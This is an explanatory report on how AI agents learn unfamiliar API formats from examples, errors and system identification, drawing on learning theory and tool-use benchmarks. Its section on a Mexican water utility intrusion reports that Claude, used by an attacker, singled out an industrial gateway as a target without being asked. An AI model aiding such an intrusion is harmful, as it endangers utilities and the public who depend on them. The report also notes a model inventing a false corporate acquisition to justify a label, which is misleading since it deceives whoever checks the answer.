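Copying can explain how an agent reproduces an unfamiliar field name or keeps an identifier's punctuation, but not how it converts 1999 to 19.99, because 19.99 doesn't appear in the reply. That conversion needs something closer to a function vector, a representation of what the examples have in common. It is still a guess that agents read API replies this way, because the experiments used short language tasks and models much smaller than those behind current agents.

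### What examples alone cannot settle

A much older result shows why the prior is necessary. In 1967, E. Mark Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, which examines what a learner can discover from examples. A language here is any set of strings, such as the valid values of a field. The learner sees one string at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually reach the right language and never change again. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes a "text", which contains only valid strings, from an "informant", which also presents invalid strings and marks them as such.

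Gold proved that no learner can succeed from valid examples alone if the candidates include every finite language and even one infinite one. This rules out learning the class of regular languages, the patterns that programmers write as regular expressions. The argument also applies to a hypothetical order-code field where the candidates are all finite lists of codes plus the open-ended rule "A followed by any number".

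1. The learner sees A1 again and again. At some point it has to guess "only A1", or it would fail if that were the truth.
2. A2 then appears, and the learner sees A1 and A2 until it guesses "only A1 and A2". A3 follows, and so on.
3. Continued forever, the sequence contains every code, so the open-ended rule is correct. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times.

A learner that adopted the open-ended rule at the start would avoid this, but it would be wrong whenever the true list was finite, and no valid code could contradict the rule. Similarly, if a `status` field is "open" or "closed" in 20 records, those records can't rule out "pending".

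Examples therefore settle a format only if the learner also has a way to restrict or rank the candidates. Dana Angluin later showed that one sufficient restriction is that any given string belongs to only finitely many of the candidate languages. Common date formats meet this condition. The date 03/04/2026 leaves the order of day and month open, but 25/04/2026 settles it. If dates are spread evenly over the year, about 60% of them have a day above 12, and the chance that three dates all leave the order open is about 6%. But if a service bills on the first of every month, its dates run 01/02, 01/03, 01/04 and never settle the order. The agent then has to rely on its knowledge that monthly bills are more common than bills on consecutive days in January.

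Gold's theorem has been used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language, though views differ about what it shows (Johnson, 2004). Gold's standard is very strict, because the learner must end up exactly right for every candidate and every order of examples. An agent only needs to be right often enough for its task. It may also be able to send a value it is unsure about and see whether the service rejects it, so the service acts somewhat like an informant.

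### Learning API functions from demonstrations

Patel and colleagues, who gave agents example calls instead of documentation, compared several ways of presenting the examples. A demonstration in their study is a record of one successful use of a function: the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the call itself. They collected these from agents that had the proper documentation, then gave new agents one of four things:

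- the original documentation;
- a random sample of the demonstrations;
- a description of the function that a model had written from the same sample;
- that description with the example calls attached.

The tasks came from WorkBench, the retail part of τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, and CRMArena, which simulates work with customer records. OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o acted as agents and wrote descriptions, while Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2B only wrote descriptions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with five demonstrations per function, averaged over three trials.

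| Tasks and agent | Original documentation | Demonstrations | Written description | Description and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, o3-mini | 24.2 | 41.5 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| WorkBench, GPT-4o-mini | 17.2 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| WorkBench, GPT-4o | 17.3 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| τ-Bench, o3-mini | 78.6 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 41.0 |
| τ-Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 42.1 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| τ-Bench, GPT-4o | 86.3 | 54.6 | 27.7 | 58.2 |
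| CRMArena, o3-mini | 72.1 | 69.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 |
| CRMArena, GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| CRMArena, GPT-4o | 84.5 | 66.3 | 8.2 | 54.1 |

On τ-Bench and CRMArena, agents always did best with the original documentation, usually by a wide margin. This is the main reason Patel and colleagues call the problem hard even for the best models of early 2025. WorkBench looks like an exception, but they suspect that the demonstrations had an unfair advantage there because the test tasks often had the same form as the demonstrated ones. An agent could therefore adapt an old call without understanding the function.

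More demonstrations did not help. On WorkBench, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 50.7% with five demonstrations per function to 40.1% with 35, and o3-mini's stayed at about 40%. On the other two sets, agents given raw demonstrations often scored zero with 15 or more because the text no longer fitted into the prompt, so those scores don't measure how well models learn from longer lists.

The written descriptions did worst in all but two rows, where the original documentation did worse. Some descriptions left out parameters that appeared in the demonstrations or added ones that did not exist. For a plotting function, GPT-4o invented a parameter called `data`. A program that listed the parameters actually used fixed these errors in the OpenAI models and Gemma, but Mixtral's descriptions often still included no parameters.

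Other errors were cases of the problem that Gold identified. WorkBench has optional parameters for the earliest and latest time in a search. Descriptions based on many demonstrations tended to present these parameters as required, and Patel and colleagues suspect this is because the demonstrations used them so often. Successful calls alone cannot show whether a parameter is required or just always used, because they include no call that failed for lack of it. Agents given these descriptions filled in the parameters unnecessarily, sometimes with a time zone that the function rejected.

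The most damaging omission was the "#" that must begin every order number. Half of the 14 τ-Bench functions take an order number, but none of the written descriptions mentioned the "#". When Patel and colleagues let agents practise and had a model turn the results into guidelines, the guidelines in two trials included an instruction to remove it. Adding one emphatic sentence about the "#" by hand raised the success rate from 10% to 49%. The demonstrations contained the evidence, but a summary is useful only if its writer knows which details matter, and the "#" is easy to mistake for an unimportant one.

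### Newer results

Developers of agents now supply examples along with schemas. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described a support-ticket tool whose schema defines a due date only as text. The date could be written as 2024-11-06 or Nov 6, 2024, and a user's identifier could be 12345 or USR-12345. Three sample calls show which formats to use. They also show when to fill in optional fields, since the call for a critical bug includes full contact details and the call for a routine request includes none. In Anthropic's tests, such examples raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%. They help partly because a developer picks them to resolve ambiguities, whereas an agent that learns from whatever a service returns has no examples chosen for that purpose.

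The demonstrations in WorkBench contained calls but not the responses to them. Mao and colleagues tested whether seeing responses helps, using much stronger models. Before any task, a model tried out the tools in an isolated copy of the environment and saved the responses. At each step of a task, the agent saw up to three short excerpts from these responses along with the usual documentation. On 800 tasks from a standard test of tool use, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 41.75% to 49.75%. A repeat with three pairs of runs gave a smaller gain of 6.3 points. The same model gained 5.2 points on WorkBench. Qwen3.5-397B, which already completed 55% of the 800 tasks without the excerpts, gained only 1.6 points.

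The improvement came from the responses. When Mao and colleagues showed the agent the saved calls without the responses, it did no better than with documentation alone. When they included the responses but kept the amount of text the same, it scored 3.6 points higher than with the calls alone. The excerpts shown at each step came from different tools, so the agent generally saw only one example of each format. Showing one excerpt instead of three lowered the score by 3 points, and showing five brought no gain over three.

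They also found that summaries don't always do harm. Careful rewrites of the saved responses worked as well as the originals, whereas short notes that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had made while trying out the tools scored 7.3 points lower. As with the missing "#", the harm comes from losing detail. Mao and colleagues also changed every identifier in the saved responses and tested Qwen3-8B on 200 file-handling tasks. Its success rate moved by half a point, within the range of chance, so the agent was evidently using the structure of the examples rather than their particular values.

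## How does an agent recognise what kind of system it is dealing with?

An agent can infer from three prices that one field in a shop's records is probably in cents. If it can tell that the records come from Stripe, a payments company with a well-documented API, it doesn't have to infer this, because Stripe gives amounts in the currency's smallest unit. An amount of 1999 means 19.99 US dollars or 1,999 yen. Identifying the system correctly can replace dozens of separate inferences, since the agent can also use other information its model has about Stripe, such as how the API divides long lists into pages and what its error codes mean.

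Knowing a product's name helps even when the model remembers little about the product, because an agent with web access can use the name to find the manual. An agent that can't name the product may still recognise the toolkit its developers used, a standard it follows or the general kind of system, and what the model knows about any of these may be enough. In the inventory example, the agent needed only a loose guess at the toolkit.

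### Traces in a reply

Some standards give replies a recognisable shape. GraphQL is a query language for APIs in which the client lists the fields it wants, and the reply arranges them in the same way under a field called `data`. OData, a standard for sharing business data, puts a list of records under `value` and adds a field whose name begins with `@odata`. The same bolt might look like this in GraphQL:

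```
{ "data": { "items": [ {"name": "hex bolt"} ] } }
```

and like this in OData:

```
{ "@odata.context": "$metadata#Items",
  "value": [ {"name": "hex bolt"} ] }
```

A field called `@odata.context` is much better evidence of OData than a `data` wrapper is of GraphQL, because hardly any other software uses `@odata.context`, while many unrelated APIs wrap their replies in `data`. To conclude that a system uses GraphQL, an agent needs more evidence, such as an `errors` list whose entries each have a `message` and a `path`.

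An agent that recognises OData can filter records with the standard `$filter` parameter and can usually read a schema that the service publishes. If it recognises GraphQL, it needs to check the response body for errors even when the status code is 200, because many GraphQL services return 200 for a failed request and report the failure under `errors`.

The wording of an error can be a trace too. When a client requests something that does not exist, Django REST framework by default returns a single field, `detail`, with the text "Not found." FastAPI, another Python toolkit, returns the same field with the text "Not Found", with a capital F and no full stop. Version strings, which identify a server's software and sometimes its release, are the plainest traces, but the owner can remove or change them.

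Web pages contain more clues, though these are often scattered. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present *ValQID*, a system that identifies the maker and type of network devices, such as routers and cameras, from their web management pages. They point out that a setting's name may reveal little until one looks at the form it belongs to and what happens when a user submits that form. In one example, the server identifies itself only as "NVR Webserver" (NVR stands for network video recorder). ValQID combined what the page's language menu does with other features of the reply and correctly identified the device as a video recorder made by Hanbanggaoke.

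ValQID doesn't examine everything on a page. It has a stock of questions, such as what a form is for, and it estimates the net value of each one before asking it:

net value = *ℓ*(before) − *ℓ*(after) − *λc*

Here *ℓ* is a measure of error that falls as the system gives more probability to the right maker and type, *c* is the computing time the question takes, and *λ* sets how much that time matters. In use, the right maker and type are unknown, so a trained component predicts each question's net value, and the system stops when no remaining question has a positive predicted value. For the video recorder, the question about the language menu had a predicted value of 0.50. Once ValQID had the answer, the best remaining question had a predicted value of −0.20, so it stopped. Choosing questions this way cut their number by 45% on one collection of pages and 53% on another, with almost no change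 in accuracy. An agent faces a similar decision, since every further check requires another call.

### Matching known strings and combining weak clues

Security tools have long identified systems with signature databases. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) describes the rule list of Nmap, a widely used network scanner, as containing messages to send to a service and expressions to match against its replies. Exact matching is fast and repeatable, and anyone can check which rule produced a result. A language model adds little when a reply contains a string as distinctive as `@odata.context`.

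The main difficulty is keeping the rules up to date. Yang and colleagues note that somebody has to revise them whenever new devices appear or the pages on existing ones change. A redesign can break a signature even if a human reader would still recognise the product. For example, a rule that depended on the full stop in "Not found." would stop working if a developer changed the punctuation.

Lookup services can have large gaps in coverage. *What's on My Network?* (Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) tested Fingerbank, a commercial service that identifies devices from their network traffic. Fingerbank labelled only about 36% of the devices, and some labels were wrong. For example, it classed a device from Wink, a smart-home brand, as a generic Samsung Android phone.

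Language models can use clues that don't match any rule. Mahmood and colleagues studied network traffic that included the names of servers a device contacts, the name it gives itself on the network and the prefix of its hardware address, which manufacturers obtain in blocks. They checked five clues separately on 245 devices that experts had labelled, and none identified the brand in more than a third of the cases where that clue was available. The hardware prefix did so in only 18.5%, and it often failed because it belonged to the maker of a chip inside the device. A language model trained to read the clues together named the right brand for 93.2% of the devices. For 49% of the devices, hiding any single clue left the model's answer unchanged.

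Weak clues that point the same way add up, as the three prices did, but only if they are reasonably independent. For example, when two brands sell the same hardware under different names, all the clues can point to the wrong brand.

Language models are slow and expensive, but they can also help extend the databases by writing rules that a fast program applies. Sarabi and colleagues trained a language model on the short texts that internet services send to identify themselves, grouped similar texts and derived signatures from the groups. According to *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (2026), this method found devices and server products missing from Recog, an existing signature database.

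### How accurately do models label devices?

Mahmood and colleagues took their training data from IoT Inspector, a project that collected traffic from more than 6,000 homes between 2019 and 2022. Owners had not labelled over half of the devices, so the researchers used a larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to infer the manufacturers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the resulting 216,000 device profiles. To test it on data from another source, they used traffic recorded in a laboratory with 93 smart-home devices, some of it captured over a virtual private network.

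| Method | Right maker (%) |
|---|---|
| Fingerbank | 25.90 |
| Language model without training for the task | 62.30 |
| Majority vote based on the hardware prefix alone | 72.30 |
| Language model with a few retrieved examples | 72.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the device profiles | 92.95 |

The untrained model did far better than the lookup service but ten points worse than a simple vote on a single clue. General knowledge of brands and products evidently helped but was not enough, and training on device profiles made up much of the shortfall. The models date from 2024, and current untrained models would probably do better.

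The study also reports 98.69% accuracy on IoT Inspector devices held back from training, but only 70.40% of the answers matched the label exactly. The higher figure also counts answers that reviewers found reasonable, such as Google for a device labelled Nest, a brand Google owns. This lenient grading is fair for most purposes, but the 93.2% accuracy on devices labelled by experts is better evidence.

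Yang and colleagues used recorded web replies, which are closer to what an agent reads. The replies came from two public collections, DevTag and BLMProbe, which share their names with earlier identification systems. An answer counted as right only if it correctly identified both the maker and the type of device.

| System | DevTag replies (%) | BLMProbe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DevTag, no language model | 55.58 | 4.39 |
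| Qwen3.5, general-purpose language model | 32.46 | 47.25 |
| RoBERTa, small language model trained for the task | 86.10 | 86.15 |
| BLMProbe, uses language models and training | 91.99 | 91.44 |
| ValQID | 95.30 | 96.63 |

DevTag almost stopped working outside its own collection, the usual weakness of a method fitted to known text. On that collection, though, it did much better than Qwen3.5, a recent general-purpose model, which named the right maker for 70% of the replies but the right type for only 36%. On the BLMProbe replies, Qwen3.5 did better on types (79%) than on makers (52%). The DevTag collection has 20 device types and BLMProbe has five, which probably explains some of the difference in type accuracy. The trained systems had also learned how each collection uses its labels, while a general model has to guess whether a given device counts as a router or a gateway. An agent that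 only has to use the device may not need that distinction.

BLMProbe uses one language model to propose labels and a second to check them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that BLMProbe was 95.86% accurate across several network protocols, a few points higher than in the newer comparison.

ValQID's results suggest that exact strings and meaning are both useful. The full system got 95% of the DevTag replies right. Without its questions about the page, it got 88.21%. When the researchers kept the questions but removed the part that looks for character patterns, along with some statistical corrections, it got 89.32%.

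These tests were easier than meeting an unknown system, because every maker in the test data also appeared in the training data. ValQID also did much worse on rare makers. It named the right maker in 95.91% of all replies, but its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed devices and false matches, was 66.28% for the DevTag makers with the fewest training examples.

### New makers, shared parts and invented reasons

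Mahmood and colleagues' held-back data included 132 devices from 128 makers outside the training set, and the Llama model named the right maker for 118 of these devices (89.4%). A signature database would have needed an entry for each maker. But Llama's original training on general text probably covered many of these companies. For instance, it gave Signify as the maker of Philips Lighting products, although the device profiles did not mention that change of name. The result therefore shows that a model can connect clues to companies covered in its training, but not how well it would identify a maker that appears nowhere in that training.

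When evidence is thin, the model can invent a connection. It attributed a Lenovo device to Intel and explained that one company had acquired the other, which never happened. Most such errors occurred when the hardware prefix was generic and server names were uninformative or missing. Someone checking the answer would find a coherent reason for it, whereas a database with no matching entry returns nothing. Mahmood and colleagues warn that the explanations are plausible justifications and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

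Shared components caused many of the other mismatches. The model's answer matched the label in 1.2% of cases for devices labelled Intel Corporate and in 60% for Espressif, whose chips are in many smart-home products. The model often named the brand of the finished device where the label named the maker of a part, and both answers can be correct. The same ambiguity exists in software. The shape of a reply may show that a service uses Django REST framework without showing whose inventory program the developers built with it. From the framework, an agent can guess how the pages work, but not what `quantity` means.

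Looking up clues on the web can make a model worse at identifying a system. GPT-4o's agreement with experts was 0.82 when it reasoned from the clues alone and 0.27 when it also had web search results, which were full of marketing text. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Search worked only when the maker's name already appeared in the clues.

### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

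In the best-documented case from outside a laboratory, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into Mexican government organisations and a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 artefacts, mostly scripts that the AI models had written.

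The attacker had Claude survey the utility's office network, where it found a server running vNode, which passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Within hours of the attacker gaining access, Claude had recognised the server as a gateway towards the utility's industrial systems and judged it an important target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) Claude then consulted the vendor's documentation. Attempts to enter through the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control systems.

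Claude recognised a known product. vNode is commercial software, and *vNode Automation*, a trade fair listing from all about automation, describes it as an industrial platform that connects the two kinds of network. With the product name, Claude could draw on what it had learned about such platforms and find the manual for the rest. To judge the server important, Claude also had to infer from what a gateway does what it might lead to at a water utility. A gateway that the utility had built itself, without a public manual, would have been a much harder test, because Claude would have had to work out an interface nobody had described.

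Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* stresses that Claude had "no ICS-specific prompting", or no instructions about industrial control systems. Claude may still have been able to tell that it was inside a water utility, where industrial equipment is expected. A single success also doesn't show how often Claude misjudged other servers. Dragos writes that the same work usually takes considerably longer by hand, but this is an experienced firm's judgement, and nobody timed a person on the same network.

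Other accounts add little independent confirmation. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's security information body, cites Dragos, and SecurityWeek also worked from Dragos's report. Dragos counts 11 government organisations in the wider campaign, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, which draws on Gambit's findings, counts nine.

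Dragos also has a commercial interest. The page offering its report promotes the Dragos Platform, and SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company launched an AI assistant for industrial security in June 2026. Dragos's advice that utilities need monitoring inside their industrial networks, as well as barriers around them, suits that business. Its more modest conclusions are therefore easier to trust. Dragos writes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" but can make industrial systems more visible to attackers already inside an office network, which matters to any owner who relies on intruders not recognising such equipment.

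The judgement about novel capabilities may not hold for long. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) reports on research in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

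## How do replies and error messages correct the next request?

When an agent can't identify a product, or the product has no public manual, it has to learn by trial and error what a correct request looks like. Each reply rules out some of the possibilities the agent was considering, and how many depends largely on what the error message contains.

### One request, 20 possible forms

Suppose that an agent needs all the bookings a delivery service has received since 25 April 2026. It is sure that the request needs a field for the starting date, but it knows neither the field's name nor the date format. It considers four names and five formats:

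- `date`, `from`, `since` or `start_date`;
- 2026-04-25, 25/04/2026, 04/25/2026, 25 Apr 2026 or 1777075200, which is the same date in seconds since the start of 1970.

This makes 20 combinations. Exactly one of them works, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

If the service returns only "bad request" for every wrong request, each failure rules out just one combination. With 20 equally likely combinations, the agent needs (1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5 attempts on average.

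If the service checks the name first and reports the first fault it finds, the agent changes the name until the service accepts it, then changes the format. Finding the name takes 2.5 attempts on average and finding the format takes 3. The first request with the right name also tests a format, so one attempt counts towards both and the average total is 2.5 + 3 − 1 = 4.5. A service that reports both faults at once lowers the average further, since the agent can then change the name and the format together.

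If an error message gives the parameter's correct name and format, such as "expected start_date as YYYY-MM-DD", the agent doesn't have to guess and needs at most two attempts.

| What the error contains | Average attempts | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only "bad request" | 10.5 | 20 |
| The first faulty part | 4.5 | 8 |
| Every faulty part | 3.5 | 5 |
| The right name and format | 1.95 | 2 |

A good prior can make up for a poor error message. An agent might give one of 20 combinations a 60% chance, because most software it remembers works that way, and split the remaining 40% equally among the other 19. It would then need 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 attempts on average, even if the service returned only "bad request".

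Error messages can correct a request only if the service rejects it. Many services in Decrop and colleagues' tests ignored unknown fields. Such a service might answer a request containing `since` with every booking it has. A service might also return bookings from the wrong period, without an error, if the request contains an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2026. An agent can catch both mistakes by checking the dates of the bookings it receives.

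### Learning by asking questions

Gold's theorem concerns a learner that can only watch valid examples go by. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, studied a learner that may ask questions, and the result is much more encouraging. It covers regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. The learner may put two kinds of question to a teacher who knows the language:

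- In a membership query, the learner presents one sequence and asks whether it belongs to the language.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the language. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the description gets wrong.

An invented file service with three calls, `open`, `read` and `close`, shows how the method works. Its one file must be open before a client can read or close it, and opening it twice is an error. The "language" is the set of call sequences in which every call succeeds.

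1. The learner tries each call on its own. `open` succeeds, while `read` and `close` fail.
2. It proposes the simplest description that fits, which is that `open` always works and the other two never do.
3. The teacher rejects this and returns the counterexample `open`, `read`, which succeeds.
4. Since `read` works after `open` but not at the start, `open` must have put the service into a new state. The learner tries all three calls from there. It finds that a second `open` fails, that `read` can follow `read`, and that `read` fails again after `close`, so `close` must lead back to the starting state.
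5. It proposes a description with three states: file closed, file open, and a state for sequences that already contain a failure. The teacher confirms it.

The learner needed answers about 17 sequences and made two proposals. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof with explicit limits. If the smallest machine for the language has *m* states, there are *k* different symbols and the longest counterexample has *n* of them, the learner needs at most *m* equivalence queries and about

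*m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log₂ *n*

membership queries. For the file service this comes to 39. The number grows polynomially, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the work, whereas a search through all possible machines would soon become hopeless.

A learner can need far fewer queries if the teacher answers a wrong guess with a counterexample. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that if the teacher answers only yes or no, a learner may need at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find a language that consists of a single string of *n* zeros and ones. For a string of 20 digits, that is more than a million. With counterexamples, one query is enough, because the learner can propose that no string is valid and the teacher has to return the one that is. An agent that receives only "bad request" has to guess repeatedly, like the learner who hears only yes or no. An error that names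 the accepted field acts as a counterexample, since it gives the agent a valid value that it may not have considered.

### Assumptions that real services break

Angluin's teacher is still the basis of research on learning such machines, according to *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary web service makes a poor teacher, mainly because it has no endpoint for equivalence queries, in which a client submits its complete theory of how the service works and gets back a counterexample if the theory is wrong.

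Angluin's later paper offers a substitute, which is to test the description on randomly chosen cases. If a description were wrong about 5% or more of requests, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random tests, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. The agent therefore gets a description that is probably nearly right, provided the random requests resemble the ones it will send later. Fifty-nine tests would almost certainly miss a rule that applies only to bookings made on 29 February.

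The Oxford proof also assumes that the learner knows all the symbols in advance, which for an API would mean knowing every field name. If the delivery service's field were called `booked_after`, all 20 of the agent's combinations would fail, and the agent would never learn why from bare errors.

Each membership query also has to start from the same state. Fortz and colleagues point out that resetting a system may not be possible, and that real systems run in noisy environments and are often reachable only through other components. An agent that cancels a booking as a test may be unable to restore it, so its next experiment would start from a different state. If an overloaded component between the agent and the service rejects a correct request, the agent may rule out the right combination. Services that store data also have very many states, and Fortz and colleagues note that learning can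 quickly become very resource-intensive when data values are involved.

Agents usually need much less information than Angluin's learner, and they use their priors to try likely candidates first. But they lack its guarantee of a correct result, so experiments are needed to measure how well they learn from replies.

### Learning undocumented functions by using them

OpaqueToolsBench, the benchmark that Hallinan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests this in three environments. The first, BFCL-Opaque, has 150 short tasks, such as finding the current weather or the area of a polygon. Each task comes with two to four functions, renamed `function_1`, `function_2` and so on. The hardest version also omits the descriptions and all parameter information. Two easier versions keep either the descriptions or the parameter names.

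The researchers also built a method, ToolObserver, that lets an agent write the missing documentation from experience:

1. The agent attempts the task with whatever descriptions it has, which at first may be none. Its instructions tell it to guess and try plausible values if it doesn't know what a function does.
2. A second model, the editor, reads the record of the calls and what each returned, including errors.
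3. The editor rewrites the descriptions of the functions the agent called, leaving alone any that already work.
4. The agent tries the task again with the new descriptions. The loop ends when the editor has nothing to change, or after ten rounds.

The editor does not see the right answers to these tasks. Only the agent's final attempt counts towards its score.

Hallinan and colleagues compared this with an earlier method, *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025), which improves each tool's documentation separately before any task begins. A model sends the tool made-up requests until it has a set of working examples, then revises the documentation to prevent the errors it still makes.

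In the hardest version, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.80 with ToolObserver and 0.44 with Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt also used about 1.7 million tokens for exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tried hundreds of functions, most of them irrelevant to the task. Some of ToolObserver's advantage in accuracy probably comes from practice on the same task that the researchers then scored.

The version that kept the descriptions but removed the parameters shows most clearly how an agent can recover. The agents at first scored 0 because they repeatedly called functions without any arguments. After using ToolObserver, GPT-5 scored 0.86, against 0.95 with full documentation. This is probably because the tasks use real functions, many of them written in Python, and Python's standard error message for a missing required argument includes the argument's name. Failed calls could therefore reveal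 the parameter names that the researchers had removed.

The agents also learned fast. GPT-5 needed an average of 3.44 rounds in the hardest version and 2.22 when it had the parameter names. But interpreting the record takes some skill. In one set of these tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 0.62 with GPT-5's edits to the descriptions and 0.54 with its own.

### Valid replies that are merely bad

The other two environments contain tools that even their makers find hard to describe. In the chess environment, the agent picks a tool on each turn, sends it the position and plays the move it returns. One set has four tools, each of which plays strongly in a single phase of the game, such as the opening, and makes random legal moves otherwise. Another set has three tools of different playing strengths.

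The search environment has 830 questions that need information from many documents. The agent has nine search tools, each covering a different part of the collection. A second version adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection.

These tools stay the same from task to task, so ToolObserver runs on a separate set of training tasks. Here the editor does learn how well the agent did. It reads the records in batches of ten and proposes descriptions for each batch. It then merges the proposals, keeping only patterns that appear in several batches. The loop runs for three rounds.

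The table gives GPT-5's results. The percentages are how often it picked the best tool in chess and how often it was right in the other tasks. The last column is the share of the loss from missing documentation that ToolObserver recovered.

| Task | Before learning | After ToolObserver | Full documentation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions without parameter information | 0 | 86 | 95 | 90% |
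| Chess, four phases | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 41% |
| Chess, three strengths | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 | 6% |
| Search, nine tools | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 86% |
| Search, ten tools | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 | 5% |

Picking at random among four chess tools would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-5 started with no useful information about them. The low figure for the three strengths is partly due to strict scoring, which counts choosing the second-strongest tool as a mistake even if that tool is good enough to win. On the Elo scale of playing strength, GPT-5 rose from 1,572 to 1,756 with these tools, but it reached 2,341 with full documentation.

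Chess tools rarely return anything as informative as a missing-argument error. Any legal move is a valid reply, so a random move looks the same as a strong one until its consequences appear. The editor had to judge each tool from the board after ten moves, even though the agent may have used several tools in that time.

A rough calculation shows how much more slowly an agent learns from whether a tool left it better off than from a specific error message. Suppose a good tool leaves the agent better off in 60% of trials and a poor one in 40%. Each favourable result multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Ten trials of a good tool give, on average, six favourable results and four unfavourable ones, which multiplies the odds by 1.5² = 2.25. At that rate, going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 57 trials, whereas the agent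 can learn which argument is missing from a single error that names it.

With evidence this weak, the editor can also learn false things. It described the opening tool as best in "simplified positions, especially endgames", where that tool plays at random. It also described the weakest of the three tools as the choice for a decisive solution and the strongest as best for defence, although they differed only in strength. Play2Prompt's descriptions of the chess tools covered the notation for positions and moves in detail but included almost nothing about when each tool plays well. Single calls are enough for a model to work out the notation, but not a tool's playing strength.

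The search results fit the contrast between errors and valid replies less well. With nine tools, GPT-5 recovered most of what it had lost, even though a search tool gives no error when it returns poor documents. GPT-5 may have been able to tell from the documents' subjects which part of the collection each tool covered. The gain nearly disappeared when the tenth tool was available. Knowing that a tool covers academic papers is less useful when another tool covers them too, because the agent must then learn which of the two ranks results better for a given question. The differences are also small for a test of 747 questions, where chance can move a score by a point or two.

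Hallinan and colleagues' results can't establish that explicit errors made the difference, because the environments also differ in other ways, such as the number of rounds and the difficulty of the tasks. A more direct test is to add error messages to faults that normally produce none. Panthi and Abdelfattah did this, according to Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They attached a notice to a tool's result, describing what was wrong with it and listing tools that could help. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with deliberate tool faults, this raised the success rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

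### What a useful error contains

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) changed only the error message. Their models played 50 small text adventure games, in which the player types commands to move between three rooms and handle objects. A model had to write a plan of up to four commands to win the game. If a command was impossible, a program rejected the plan, returned one of four messages and let the model try again, up to four calls in all.

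In one game, the model's plan included opening a chest that was already open. The plainest of four error messages was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (Counting starts at zero, so this is the second command.) The second message gave the fault's location and repeated the rejected command in a labelled record. The third and fourth also listed up to 12 commands allowed at that point, one in prose and the other in a labelled record.

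| Message after a failure | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same with allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same with allowed commands, as a record | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of allowed commands. Prose worked about as well as a labelled record, so the layout made little difference.

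Knowing the location of the fault helped much less here than in the delivery example, where it cut the average from 10.5 attempts to 4.5. One reason is that the plain rejection already included the number of the faulty command, so the second version added little. The other is that the delivery agent had a short list of candidates to choose from, while a player who learns that "open chest" is impossible still has to think of a command the game will accept.

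More attempts did not make up for a poor message. With the plain rejection, Qwen won four out of 15 of the games, whether it had four calls or eight. With the fullest message, it won 11 with four calls and 12 with eight. An agent that receives no new information tends to keep making the same kinds of mistake.

Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks to see what happens when the checking program misses a fault. The program ran only one test on each answer, and all of Qwen's first answers passed. One of them was wrong, but only the hidden tests detected it, so the model never received an error to learn from. A misread unit or date in an API reply can go undetected in the same way.

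These were small models playing simple games, and results for other tasks are mixed. Woo and colleagues cite a study by Prokopiou and colleagues of agents that write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. The database's own error messages helped those agents about as much as feedback based on the schema did. Noticing the failure and trying again mattered more than the type of feedback. Database errors often point to the faulty part of a query, so the schema-based feedback may have had little to add.

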